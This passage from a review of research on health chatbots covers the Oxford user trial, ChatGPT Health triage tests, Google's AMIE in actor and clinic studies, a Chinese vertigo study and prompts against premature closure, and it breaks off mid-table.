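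Each participant worked on up to two of ten written scenarios, which included a common cold, gallstones, pneumonia and a subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). Each scenario described the person's symptoms, daily life and medical history, along with irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what to pass on. They then chose the service needed (self-care, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department or an ambulance) and named every medical condition they considered relevant.

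Three doctors had revised the scenarios until they agreed on the right level of care. Four other doctors, who did not know the agreed level, listed the conditions they would consider. A participant's second answer counted as correct if it included any condition from the combined list. The level of care had to match exactly, so if the doctors had chosen an ambulance, choosing the emergency department was marked wrong, just as staying at home was.

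The researchers preregistered the trial, publishing its design and analysis plan in advance so that they could not later pick whichever analysis looked best. They later added the tests of the models alone. They replaced 98 participants whose chatbot never replied because of technical faults. Another 101 people dropped out after being assigned to a group, in similar numbers from all four groups, so neither problem is likely to explain the results.

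### Models alone, people with models, and people without

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition (%) | Chose the right level of care (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8 | 55.5 |
| People with a model | at most 34.5 | at most 44.2 |
| People without a model | more than 40 | about 43 |

The figures for people using a model are upper limits for all three groups. The control group's 40% comes from Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition, which would put the control group's score at no more than about 48%. Across all four groups, 43.0% of answers about the level of care were right, and the reported test statistics imply that each chatbot group was within about two points of the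 control group.

The models nearly always named a relevant condition when they had the full scenario, so most of the loss in accuracy on that question arose in the conversation. This comparison somewhat favours the models if they listed more conditions than the participants, who named 1.33 on average, because one match was enough. The models chose the wrong level of care in more than four cases in ten, even with all the facts. Perfect communication would have helped GPT-4o's users with that choice, but Llama 3 alone did not do significantly better than the people who consulted it.

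All four groups tended to underestimate the need for care, which is more dangerous than overestimating it. The chatbots did not measurably correct this tendency. GPT-4o's users were still more willing than the control group to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Where the right answer was lost

In conversation, GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of cases, Llama 3 in 67.0% and Command R+ in 73.2%. On average, this was about 26 percentage points lower than the 94.9% the models achieved when given the full scenarios. Participants included a relevant condition in their final answers even less often, by at least another 34 points. Roughly half of the people who received a relevant suggestion, or more, did not include one in their answer.

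Part of this second loss may come from how the researchers counted. They used GPT-4o to list every condition named in a reply and did not tell it to exclude conditions that the chatbot had mentioned only to dismiss. The chatbots also mixed good suggestions with poor ones. They named an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were on the lists, so participants chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random.

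The researchers examined the first loss by reading 30 conversations, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out facts needed to identify the condition. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the chatbot asked. The other nine apparently never did. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that people tend to give out information slowly rather than all at once.

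In one conversation about gallstones, the participant told Command R+ about severe stomach pain lasting an hour but not where it was or how often it came back. Dudley-Nicholson reports in *Not a real doctor* that the chatbot suggested indigestion or reflux. Some participants narrowed the conversation with closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause. One participant held facts back to check the chatbot's suggestions against them later.

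Giving the chatbot more facts did not always help. In two conversations, it began with a correct suggestion and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it built its reply around a single incidental term, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, the chatbot gave part of a US telephone number and also advised the participant to call the Australian emergency line. But one participant, who was given the kidney stone scenario, steered Llama 3 away from an early misreading and reached the right conclusion.

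A sample of 30 is too small to show how common each problem was. It also gives little support to the claim that user error caused about half of the mistakes, made in *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star. The 16 conversations were counted because the first message was incomplete, whether or not they ended badly. Doctors expect a patient's first account to be incomplete, and take a history to fill the gaps.

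### One headache, described twice

The most alarming conversation concerns a 20-year-old student with a sudden, very severe headache caused by a subarachnoid haemorrhage. A participant told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down, and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache. It advised resting in a dark, quiet room, taking ordinary painkillers, and seeing a health professional if the symptoms persisted or got worse.

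The participant had left out that the headache came on suddenly, the detail that most strongly suggests a bleed. GPT-4o's reply contained no questions, though asking how the headache began would probably have produced the missing fact, because the participant had it in writing. Even without it, a headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can mean meningitis, so these symptoms were already good reason to recommend urgent care. This is premature closure after a single message, and the harmless explanation led directly to advice to stay at home.

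Another participant with the same scenario wrote that they had suddenly developed their worst headache ever, mentioned a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, and asked what to do. GPT-4o told them to go to an emergency department or call emergency services, and named meningitis and a brain haemorrhage as possible causes.

Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, told the New York Times that "very small words make very big differences". To a doctor, however, "suddenly" is an important word because it has a high likelihood ratio for a bleed, so a more urgent reply would be reasonable. The error was reassuring the first participant, who had not used the word. It is also unclear from this pair of messages how much the wording mattered, because the second message differed in other ways, including a direct request for advice, and Laban and colleagues found that a model's results can vary widely between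 runs of the same task. Separating the effect of wording from chance would require sending each message many times.

### Simulated users did better than people

Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the participants, following instructions adapted from those for CRAFT-MD's simulated patient. The simulated user received the scenario and both questions, consulted one of the three chatbots and then gave its own answers. The researchers ran ten conversations for each pairing of chatbot and scenario, or 300 in total.

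Simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations and chose the right level of care in 57.3%, both well above the rates for human participants. Their answers also varied far less than those of people given the same scenario and chatbot. In 26 of the 30 pairings of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or none did.

The researchers also checked whether the scenarios that were hard for simulated users were hard for people. For the level of care, the slope relating people's scores to simulated users' scores was between 0.20 and 0.33, depending on the chatbot. A slope of 0.33 means that when simulated users scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another, people scored only about 3 points higher. For naming conditions, the slopes were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01, or essentially no relationship. These estimates are imprecise because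 there were only ten scenarios per chatbot, and some of the relationships could be moderate.

Exam scores were no better at predicting how well people would do with a model's help. The models usually scored above 60% on 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition, while the people given that scenario scored below 20%.

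These results count most strongly against using simulated users to predict what the public will do with a chatbot's advice. In the Oxford simulation, GPT-4o had to judge the advice and make the decision as well as answer questions, and an instruction to have no medical knowledge cannot remove what it learned in training. The concern is narrower for tests of history-taking such as CRAFT-MD, whose simulated patient only answers questions. A simulated patient may still pass on the facts more completely than a person would. If so, these tests understate how much accuracy models would lose with real people.

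### Invented illnesses and older models

The participants were not ill, and Ethan Goh, who leads a group at Stanford University that evaluates medical AI, told the New York Times that people might behave differently when asking about their own health. Real patients might do better, because someone with gallstones knows where it hurts and has a strong reason to mention it, while a participant earning £2.25 may skim a page of text. But real patients may also be frightened or in pain, and they have no written summary to consult. Bean and colleagues used scenarios to avoid putting anyone at risk, and recommend more realistic trials once chatbots do well in trials like this one.

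OpenAI objected that the trial used an old model. A spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had since retired it, and that current models were significantly better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question. These figures come from the company's own data. More follow-up questions should draw out relevant facts that many participants had but did not type. They would help less when people received a relevant suggestion but did not use it.

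Mahdi answers the objection by saying that the models already had the medical knowledge and that "the problem was interaction with people". This is persuasive for naming conditions, where the models alone scored about 95%, but less so for triage, where they scored 56% and a better model could improve the advice itself. We therefore can't predict from the trial how people would do with a chatbot from late 2026, but the trial does show that a high score on full cases is not enough to predict it either.

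*SymptomAI* (2026), a much larger experiment, tested the value of follow-up questions by randomly assigning 13,917 users of the Fitbit health app in the United States to one of five versions of a symptom-checking chatbot. The researchers expected at least one version with instructions to ask follow-up questions to list the right diagnosis among its top five more often than a version that let the user lead. Because clinicians judge the chatbot's list of diagnoses, this outcome reflects how well the system gathers and uses facts, but not whether users then accept a correct suggestion or choose the right care.

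### ChatGPT Health's triage advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions from the public, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). Clinicians wrote 30 scenarios in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as laboratory results. The researchers varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on a misleading opinion about how serious the problem was. This produced 960 messages, each sent in a new conversation.

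In this full-case test, ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24–48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. The instructions required it to choose even if it would normally ask a question first.

On cases with a single correct triage level, it did well at intermediate urgency and badly on the most and least urgent cases. It was right for 93.0% of the cases that could wait weeks and 76.9% of those that needed a doctor within 48 hours. It under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies (33 of 64 responses) and over-triaged 64.8% of the cases that needed only care at home (83 of 128). It sent none of the over-triaged patients to an emergency department and advised most of them to book an appointment.

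The emergency figure is based on only two illnesses: a worsening asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In one explanation, ChatGPT Health identified a raised carbon dioxide level as an early sign of poor breathing but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta, it never under-triaged.

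Misleading opinions from friends or family had some effect, as other people's suggested diagnoses did in earlier experiments. When two levels of care were acceptable, the recommendation changed in 13.3% of responses with such an opinion and 3.3% of those without. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care, only just the majority that the abstract reports, and some of the opinions were false alarms. Nearly all the changed recommendations were still acceptable.

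The warning for people with suicidal thoughts, a banner linking to a crisis line, was more erratic. It appeared for only 4 of 14 vignettes (short written cases). For a man who had thought about taking pills, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message gave only his symptoms and history, but in none when the message added normal laboratory results, which did not lower his risk.

OpenAI told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study did not match how health conversations usually unfold and was "a misleading reflection" of real performance. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that a system that misses emergencies when given clear clinical information is unlikely to do better with consumers' incomplete accounts. OpenAI's objection has some merit, because the instructions prevented ChatGPT Health from asking questions that might have changed its advice. But the Oxford trial gives some support to Ramaswamy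 and colleagues, because its participants were free to hold a conversation and still did worse than the models did with the full case.

### How the answer format changes the result

In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) sent the same 60 vignettes to six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but did not test ChatGPT Health. They used only the basic version of each vignette, without the added opinions or obstacles, and varied the wording of the message and the form of the reply. When a model replied in free text, two other models converted its advice into one of the four levels.

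| Wording of the case | Form of reply | Right level, all vignettes (%) | Emergencies under-triaged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with exam instructions | Letter | 81.8 | 16.7 |
| Original, without them | Free text | 80.6 | 35.4 |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 78.7 | 50.0 |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Letter | 84.4 | 20.8 |

The emergency column covers only four vignettes, the same four behind the 51.6% figure. With the original instructions, the six models under-triaged them in 8 of 48 responses (16.7%). The fair comparison is with ChatGPT Health's result on the basic versions of these vignettes, where it under-triaged one of the four (25%), not with the 51.6%. Even so, one case out of four is a very weak basis for comparing products.

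The under-triaged answers that make up the 50% in the third row were all just one level too low. For ketoacidosis described by symptoms alone, the models typically told the patient to check their blood sugar and ketones (acids that build up without insulin), be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The converting models scored this as care within 24–48 hours. When the original models had to answer the same message with a single letter, they chose the emergency department in all 12 responses.

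Restricting models to a letter answer can also make them look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues used an asthma case that language models had written under a doctor's direction. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text replies but in none of the 25 replies limited to a letter. GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 25 free-text replies and 4 of the letter replies. Both Claude models recommended it every time in either format. The format changed results in opposite directions in different cases, so there is no simple way to correct the ChatGPT Health figures.

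The symptom-only asthma vignette produced most of the failures and scored badly in every format. The doctor who checked a sample of the answers did not agree that this patient had to go to the emergency department immediately. This is one doctor's opinion against three, but it suggests that part of the reported error comes from disagreement about the right answer.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider conditional advice a defensible first reply. By their keyword count, 60% of free-text answers made seeking more urgent care conditional on information the model did not have, and 37% included a question for the patient. A one-message test ends before the patient can reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for tests with several turns in which researchers write the patient's answers in advance, so that models can ask questions without the test relying on a simulated patient.

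The Oxford results are a reason to be less comfortable with conditional advice, such as telling someone to go to hospital if their ketones are high. That person has to check their ketones and act on the result, and the Oxford participants often failed to use correct information that a chatbot had given them. A test with scripted patients, who always check and report back, would show whether the model asks the right question, but finding out whether people follow the plan requires human participants.

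### Other triage tests

Newer models have done better on some sets of cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models on questions about breathing problems. Under-triage occurred in 4.7% of ChatGPT-5.5's 150 responses, 9.3% of Gemini 3.5 Flash's and 13.3% of Grok 4.1's, while over-triage ranged from 5.3% to 7.3%. Under-triage was more common among the 50 high-risk responses from each model, at 8%, 16% and 22% respectively.

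A small pilot, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, compared ChatGPT and Gemini with the National Health Service's online symptom checker on ten vignettes. The chatbots recognised all five emergencies but sometimes recommended more urgent care than the other cases needed. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) gave the chatbots all the facts in one message, and they rated 23 emergencies too low. They expressed high confidence in all 23, so users could not have used the stated confidence to spot the errors.

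Most evidence from actual patients concerns an older technology. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* included four studies, published between 2018 and 2024. All four evaluated tools that follow fixed rules or decision trees, and none involved a language model. A decision tree asks the same questions of everyone who gives the same answers, so its safety record is weak evidence about the safety of a chatbot that may not ask any questions.

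### Which rules apply

In the US, the EU and the UK, the main legal question is whether a health chatbot counts as a medical device. The US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the EU's Medical Device Regulation and the UK's Medical Devices Regulations 2002 all cover software intended to diagnose or treat disease, so the answer depends heavily on what the maker says the product is for. OpenAI says that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew, but the company also describes it as helping to decide how urgently to encourage a visit to a clinician. *ChatGPT Health fails to escalate half of medical emergencies, research finds* reports that the product was not available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland at launch.

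Makers of medical devices generally have to show that their products are safe and perform as intended, but none of these three laws specifically requires a test in conversation. The EU's AI Act adds testing and human oversight requirements for high-risk systems, including those intended to triage emergency patients. It doesn't require a multi-turn test either, and a general chatbot offered for other purposes may not count as high-risk.

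Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that consumer health chatbots may need safety evaluation before release, as medical devices do. The form of that evaluation would matter as much as the requirement, because a test like theirs can detect a dangerous recommendation based on a complete case but not a chatbot's failure to ask how a headache began.

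## AMIE and other history-taking systems with actors and patients

The Oxford participants used general chatbots, which could answer a first message without asking any questions. Google's Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE) is a research system built to take a history before it suggests a diagnosis. Google first tested it in typed conversations with actors, then in a Boston clinic, where patients used it before seeing a doctor. A Chinese team has tried a similar system on people with vertigo, a false sense of spinning or movement. In both clinics, doctors made the final diagnosis and chose the treatment, so patients did not have to rely on the system's advice as someone using a public chatbot without supervision might.

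### How AMIE learned to take a history

Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*, describe the first version. It started from PaLM 2, a general Google language model, and learned partly from exam questions, summaries of medical notes and about 89,000 transcripts of real consultations. The transcripts covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit, and they were full of interruptions, slang and unexplained references. The researchers therefore had AMIE generate practice conversations as well, in a process called self-play because AMIE took every part:

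1. For a given disease, AMIE used web searches on typical patients, symptoms and treatments to write a fictional patient.
2. One copy of AMIE played this patient, another played the doctor, and a third decided when the conversation had reached a natural end.
3. A fourth copy, the critic, knew the correct diagnosis and told the doctor how to improve.
4. The doctor interviewed the same patient again from the start, with the earlier attempt in view. This revision happened twice.
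5. The researchers discarded conversations that ended in a wrong diagnosis, trained AMIE on the rest and repeated the process with the new version.

Each round produced 11,686 conversations about 5,230 conditions. They averaged 21 turns, compared with 150 in the real transcripts.

This training could reward premature closure, because a practice conversation with the right diagnosis could pass the accuracy filter even if the doctor had not asked enough to justify it. The critic also assessed empathy, professionalism and coherence. Every conversation had to end with a list of possible diagnoses and a plan, which Tu and colleagues acknowledge may be unrealistic for some conditions. A model trained this way has little chance to learn that some histories should end without a diagnosis.

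AMIE also works through three steps before each reply. It first summarises what the patient has said, lists possible diagnoses, notes what information is missing, and rates its confidence and the urgency of the case. It then drafts a reply that asks for the missing information, recommends emergency care if necessary, and presents diagnoses only if AMIE is confident enough. Finally, it revises the draft to remove factual errors and repetition and to show empathy. The first step resembles the written reasons in MediQ.

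### AMIE and physicians interviewing the same actors

Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care physicians on 159 scenarios from India, Canada and the UK. For each scenario, a trained actor had one typed conversation with AMIE and one with a physician, in random order and without knowing which was which. Each conversation lasted up to 20 minutes. AMIE and the physician then each ranked three to ten possible diagnoses. Three specialists judged each pair of lists without knowing which list was AMIE's.

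AMIE's lists of diagnoses were more accurate than the physicians', whether the specialists counted only the first diagnosis or as many as ten. AMIE always named ten diagnoses and the physicians averaged 5.4, so comparisons of long lists favour AMIE. Comparing only the first diagnosis is fairer, but that result depends somewhat on the grader. With the specialists' grades, chance alone would produce such a large gap about 0.2% of the time. When a language model graded the same lists, the figure was about 14%.

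Tu and colleagues gave AMIE the transcripts of the physicians' conversations to find out whether its advantage came from its questions or its reasoning. AMIE diagnosed about as accurately from these transcripts as from its own conversations, and more accurately than the physicians who had asked the questions. The researchers conclude that AMIE was about as good as the physicians at gathering information and better at interpreting it.

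They also cut each conversation off at different points and had AMIE diagnose from the turns before the cut. Ten turns were usually enough for an accurate list of diagnoses, and AMIE's and the physicians' conversations were about equally informative at every length. AMIE read each shortened transcript afresh, so the results do not show whether it would have kept an early guess too long in a live conversation.

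Both analyses used the language model as grader, and finding no difference between two sets of transcripts does not prove that they were equally good. The physicians were also at a disadvantage because they rarely take histories by live text chat and had only two practice sessions. AMIE matched their questioning in this unfamiliar medium, but the physicians might have learned more by phone or in person.

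Even so, the result contrasts with the weak questioning in CRAFT-MD and Ling's experiment. AMIE's training may have made it better at asking questions, or the actors may have been more forthcoming than the programs that answered questions in the other two studies. All three studies used different systems and different patients, so comparing them doesn't show which explanation is right.

The specialists rated AMIE higher on 30 of 32 measures of quality, and the actors on 25 of 26. AMIE wrote longer replies, which may have made it seem more attentive. The specialists found no significant difference on the other two measures, which bear directly on safety: whether the advice to escalate care was appropriate and whether the replies contained made-up statements.

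Only ten of the 159 scenarios mainly described patients with no new and worrying diagnosis, whereas much of primary care is ruling disease out. The study therefore provides little evidence about false alarms. In a separate test with simulated patients, AMIE's diagnoses were less accurate when the patient had limited English. Palepu (2026) announces in *AMIE, our research medical AI system, demonstrates real-time clinical video consultation capabilities* a later version that holds live video consultations, again in simulated settings.

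### AMIE in a Boston clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE with patients who had booked an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice. The Lancet published the study in October 2026, according to Schaekermann's notice for Google, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026).

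The version of AMIE used in the clinic ran on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model with no extra medical training that relied on detailed instructions to guide it through the stages of a consultation. After 50 conversations, the researchers switched to the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash because replies had become too slow. The clinic results therefore combine the performance of two models and are not evidence for or against the self-play training.

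Patients chatted with AMIE by text from home up to five days before their appointment. AMIE asked about the problem, gave a summary for the patient to correct, and then presented possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. The doctor received the transcript and a summary before the visit. A second physician watched each conversation live through a shared screen and afterwards talked to the patient to correct any errors.

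The patients were a selected group. Clinic staff had already judged that none of them needed emergency care. The researchers excluded people who were pregnant, had a mental health complaint, did not have English as their primary language, or had no laptop or desktop computer. The practice had 1,452 urgent care visits during the study. Of the 114 patients who started a conversation, 100 finished it and 98 also attended their appointment. Two of those who did not finish wanted to discuss a complaint that the study excluded, but their charts gave a different reason for the visit. This suggests that screening by recorded complaint will sometimes admit ineligible patients.

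#### Agreement with the final diagnosis

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who had not seen AMIE's suggestions read the patient's records and settled on a final diagnosis. AMIE had ranked it first in 55 of the 98 cases (56%), among its top three in 73 (75%) and somewhere in its list in 88 (90%). Eight of the 88 were close rather than exact matches.

These figures may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the doctors who saw the patients could read its suggestions first. For 35 patients, the final diagnosis was the treating doctor's judgement, with no test or specialist to confirm it. If the doctor had adopted a diagnosis from AMIE's list, the list would count as correct. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat lower, but still high, among the 46 patients whose diagnosis rested on a test. The difference could be due to chance or to harder cases, since doctors are more likely to order tests when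 the diagnosis is unclear.

Physicians also compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the treating doctors, without being told which was which. They considered the two lists of diagnoses equally good in 67 of 98 cases and split the rest almost evenly. They rated the doctors' plans as more practical and more cost-effective. AMIE no longer had the lead it held in the actor study, but this time the doctors could examine the patient, consult the medical record and read AMIE's transcript, while AMIE had only the conversation. The evaluators guessed which was which in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct.

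The researchers also recorded AMIE's list of possible diagnoses and its confidence after every turn. In the 55 conversations that ended with the right diagnosis ranked first, the list was more accurate from the first turn than in the other 43, and it improved as the patient said more. In those 43, the list was no better at the end than at the start. Yet AMIE's confidence rose in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

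Brodeur and colleagues compare the failed conversations to premature closure in physicians. They sorted the conversations by how they ended, which accounts for some of the contrast, and some of the 43 patients may have needed an examination that AMIE could not perform. Neither point easily explains why AMIE grew more certain as the history got longer, whether or not it was approaching the correct diagnosis. A doctor therefore could not have used that certainty to decide which suggestions to trust.

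#### Corrections without safety stops

The supervising physicians had instructions to stop a conversation if they saw a risk of harm to the patient or others, severe distress caused by the chat, a potential for clinical harm, or a request to end it. They never stopped one, but the March 2026 version of the paper reports three occasions on which they spoke up. One supervisor asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another clarified when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come.

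The published version gives higher counts. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports one made-up statement and five conversations with added clinical information. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) likewise says the supervisors corrected or added to up to six conversations. One doctor rated a conversation "somewhat harmful" because AMIE had listed cancer as a possibility and the patient became anxious.

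The first two remarks in the March version matter more than the wrong date. In both, a physician clarified something about a possible emergency that AMIE had left unclear, and an unsupervised patient would not have had that help. The absence of safety stops is therefore a result for AMIE with a physician supervising. The patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have changed what they typed.

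#### Usefulness to doctors

Doctors reported in 16 of 60 completed surveys that they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material before the visit. Those who had read it found it helpful in 33 of 44 cases and thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did in 57%. In interviews, doctors compared AMIE's notes to those of a third-year medical student and said they could spend the visit checking a history instead of collecting one. The supervising physicians warned that doctors might anchor on the suggested diagnoses.

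The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show whether these visits led to better diagnoses, took less time or caused fewer problems than ordinary ones. Such a comparison is feasible. Brodeur and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which a chatbot that took histories before specialist appointments made the consultations more efficient.

The clinic study also took place at a single academic practice, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, funded it. Many of its authors work for Google, and all eight physicians who rated the conversations were co-authors. According to Hits Radio, the researchers say the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management".

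### Vertigo patients in five Chinese centres

Vertigo is a good test of history-taking because how long attacks last and what triggers them often point to the cause. Lu, Zhang and colleagues studied vertigo diagnosis in two phases, one with written histories and one with conversations (*Conversational Large Language Models for Vestibular Diagnosis in Outpatient Clinics*, 2026).

In the first phase, ten models and five senior ear, nose and throat doctors read the same 227 structured histories. Real patients supplied 138 by filling in a questionnaire, and specialists invented the other 89 to cover rarer disorders. Each model ranked a fixed list of diagnoses. The best two, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o1, ranked the correct diagnosis first in 69.6% of cases. The specialists' majority vote was correct in 63.9%, and no model did statistically significantly better. DeepSeek-R1, which the researchers later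 used in the clinics, scored 65.6%.

In the second phase, DeepSeek-R1 interviewed outpatients at five centres. A nurse read its questions aloud and typed in the answers, leaving out only filler words and self-corrections. The model asked one question at a time and received no examination findings or test results. A typical interview had 12 questions and took nine minutes. The patient's doctor then made a diagnosis after a full assessment, without seeing the model's conclusion.

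DeepSeek-R1's diagnosis matched the doctor's in 140 of 176 cases (79.5%). Another specialist reviewed the full records of ten patients with each of the four most common disorders to check the doctors' diagnoses.

| Doctor's diagnosis | Patients | DeepSeek-R1 agreed | Second specialist agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vestibular migraine (migraine that causes vertigo) | 45 | 71% | 7 of 10 |
| Benign paroxysmal positional vertigo (brief attacks set off by head movements) | 44 | 98% | 10 of 10 |
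| Ménière disease (attacks of vertigo with hearing loss or ringing) | 30 | 90% | 9 of 10 |
| Persistent postural-perceptual dizziness (a long-lasting unsteadiness) | 28 | 68% | 9 of 10 |
| Other or combined diagnoses | 29 | 66% | not checked |

The model did best on positional vertigo, which has a distinctive trigger. For vestibular migraine, the model agreed with the doctor about as well as the second specialist did, so some of its apparent errors may reflect real uncertainty about the diagnosis. Such uncertainty cannot explain its lower score on persistent dizziness, if ten patients are a fair sample. Results also varied between centres, from 62.7% to 88.9%, partly because some centres saw more patients with positional vertigo.

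#### Why the two phases are not a test of conversation

DeepSeek-R1 scored 14 points higher in conversation than on written histories, the opposite of what most multi-turn tests have found. But Lu and colleagues warn against crediting the conversation, because the phases differed in several other ways:

- They involved different patients. The four disorders named in the table made up 84% of the cases in the clinics and 73% of the written histories, which included more rare diseases.
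- In the written phase, the model chose from a list that always contained the right answer. In the clinics, it had to name the diagnosis itself, which is usually harder.
- The standard for a correct answer differed. It was the doctor's diagnosis on the day in the clinics, but a mixture of earlier clinical diagnoses and ones assigned to invented patients in the written phase.
- A nurse took part in the conversations and may have made the answers clearer.

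Some of these differences favour the conversation and others favour the written histories, so the direction of their combined effect is uncertain. A controlled test would give the same model the questionnaire and the interview for the same patients, and ask for the diagnosis in the same form each time. A third condition, in which the model receives the finished interview as a single message, would separate the benefit of better questions from the loss of accuracy caused by receiving the answers over several turns. CRAFT-MD did something similar with its summaries.

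The clinic phase also provides little evidence on whether DeepSeek-R1 can judge when to stop. Its instructions required a definite conclusion, and it gave one in every case, including for 14 patients whose own doctors could not reach a firm diagnosis. The researchers left these patients out of the 176, which may have raised the agreement slightly, and they list the model's inability to defer as a limitation.

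### What small studies can show about rare harm

Neither clinic study recorded a disaster, but neither was large enough to expect one. Suppose that every conversation has the same chance p of a serious error. The chance of seeing none in n conversations is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that would make such a clean record only 5% likely:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

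For the 98 patients in Boston, the bound is 3.0%. At that rate, the 1,452 visits the practice had during the study would have included about 44 safety stops. The true rate may be far lower, but 98 conversations without a stop are too few to establish that. The bound applies only to patients like those in the study, with the same supervision and stopping rules.

The choice of n matters as much as the formula. Two specialists sorted the 36 disagreements in the vertigo study by their possible consequences. They found no case where the model had mistaken a life-threatening cause, or one in the brain, for a harmless disorder. Using all 176 patients as n gives an upper bound of 1.7% for this mistake. But the model can make it only when a patient has such a cause, and only one patient's diagnosis, recorded as "nonperipheral vertigo", pointed to a possible problem in the brain. The model diagnosed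 that patient correctly, but with n = 1, the upper bound on the share of such patients it would miss is 95%.

Lu and colleagues also say that serious disease was too rare in their clinics to reveal the most important errors. The specialists did find two errors that were less extreme but still consequential. The model mistook a sudden hearing loss, which needs prompt treatment, for Ménière disease, and an abnormal opening in the inner ear for positional vertigo. Only five patients had either condition, so two errors are a worrying share, but the sample is too small to give a reliable error rate.

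No patient in the Boston study went on to emergency care, so the study provides no estimate of how often AMIE would miss an emergency. Brodeur and colleagues say that AMIE's ability to detect emergencies remains unstudied in real patients.

Smaller, more frequent problems are easier to measure in a study of this size. If supervisors corrected or added to six of 98 conversations, the rate was about 6%, with a 95% interval from roughly 2% to 13%. Few of these problems would have hurt anyone, but those about emergencies show where a serious error could begin.

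Blinded raters also judged the safety of the doctors' treatment plans and of AMIE's, which were written for research and which no patient or doctor saw. They rated two of AMIE's 98 plans unfavourably and none of the doctors'. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the study doesn't show whether AMIE's plans carry a higher risk.

Larger studies would lower the upper bound on the rate of serious errors only slowly. Even with no serious errors, a study would need about 3,000 conversations to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, and about 30,000 to reach one in 10,000. If one patient in 100 had an emergency, 3,000 conversations would include only 30 emergencies. Even if the system recognised all 30, it might still miss up to about 10% of emergencies in the long run.

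Studies with actors can reach the same precision with far fewer conversations, because researchers decide how many scenarios are emergencies. If a system recognised all of 100 acted emergencies, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3%. That bound would apply only to patients who describe their symptoms as the actors do, but the Oxford participants often left out important facts.

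## Making a system wait for evidence without delaying urgent care

In the Boston clinic, a physician watched every conversation and could step in. Without a physician watching, a chatbot has to hold back a diagnosis until the evidence supports it and also recognise a patient who cannot wait that long. The easiest way to make a model more careful is to add an instruction to its prompt.

### Telling the model to be cautious

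In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) tested two prompts on five models. They used 500 MedQA questions and removed the correct option from half of them. The basic prompt allowed the models to abstain if no option was appropriate, while the cautious prompt required them to abstain unless they were highly confident that one option was clearly correct.

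They also tested open-ended replies on 861 conversations from HealthBench, which includes physicians' scoring rules, and on 191 messages that physicians wrote to provoke unsafe answers. The table shows how often (in percent) each model committed to an answer when it should have held back, first with the basic prompt and then with the cautious one.

| Model | MedQA, correct option removed | HealthBench conversations | Provocative messages |
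|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 64 → 42 | 21 → 16 | 74 → 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81 → 65 | 25 → 19 | 59 → 51 |
| Grok 3 | 75 → 29 | 24 → 16 | 90 → 76 |
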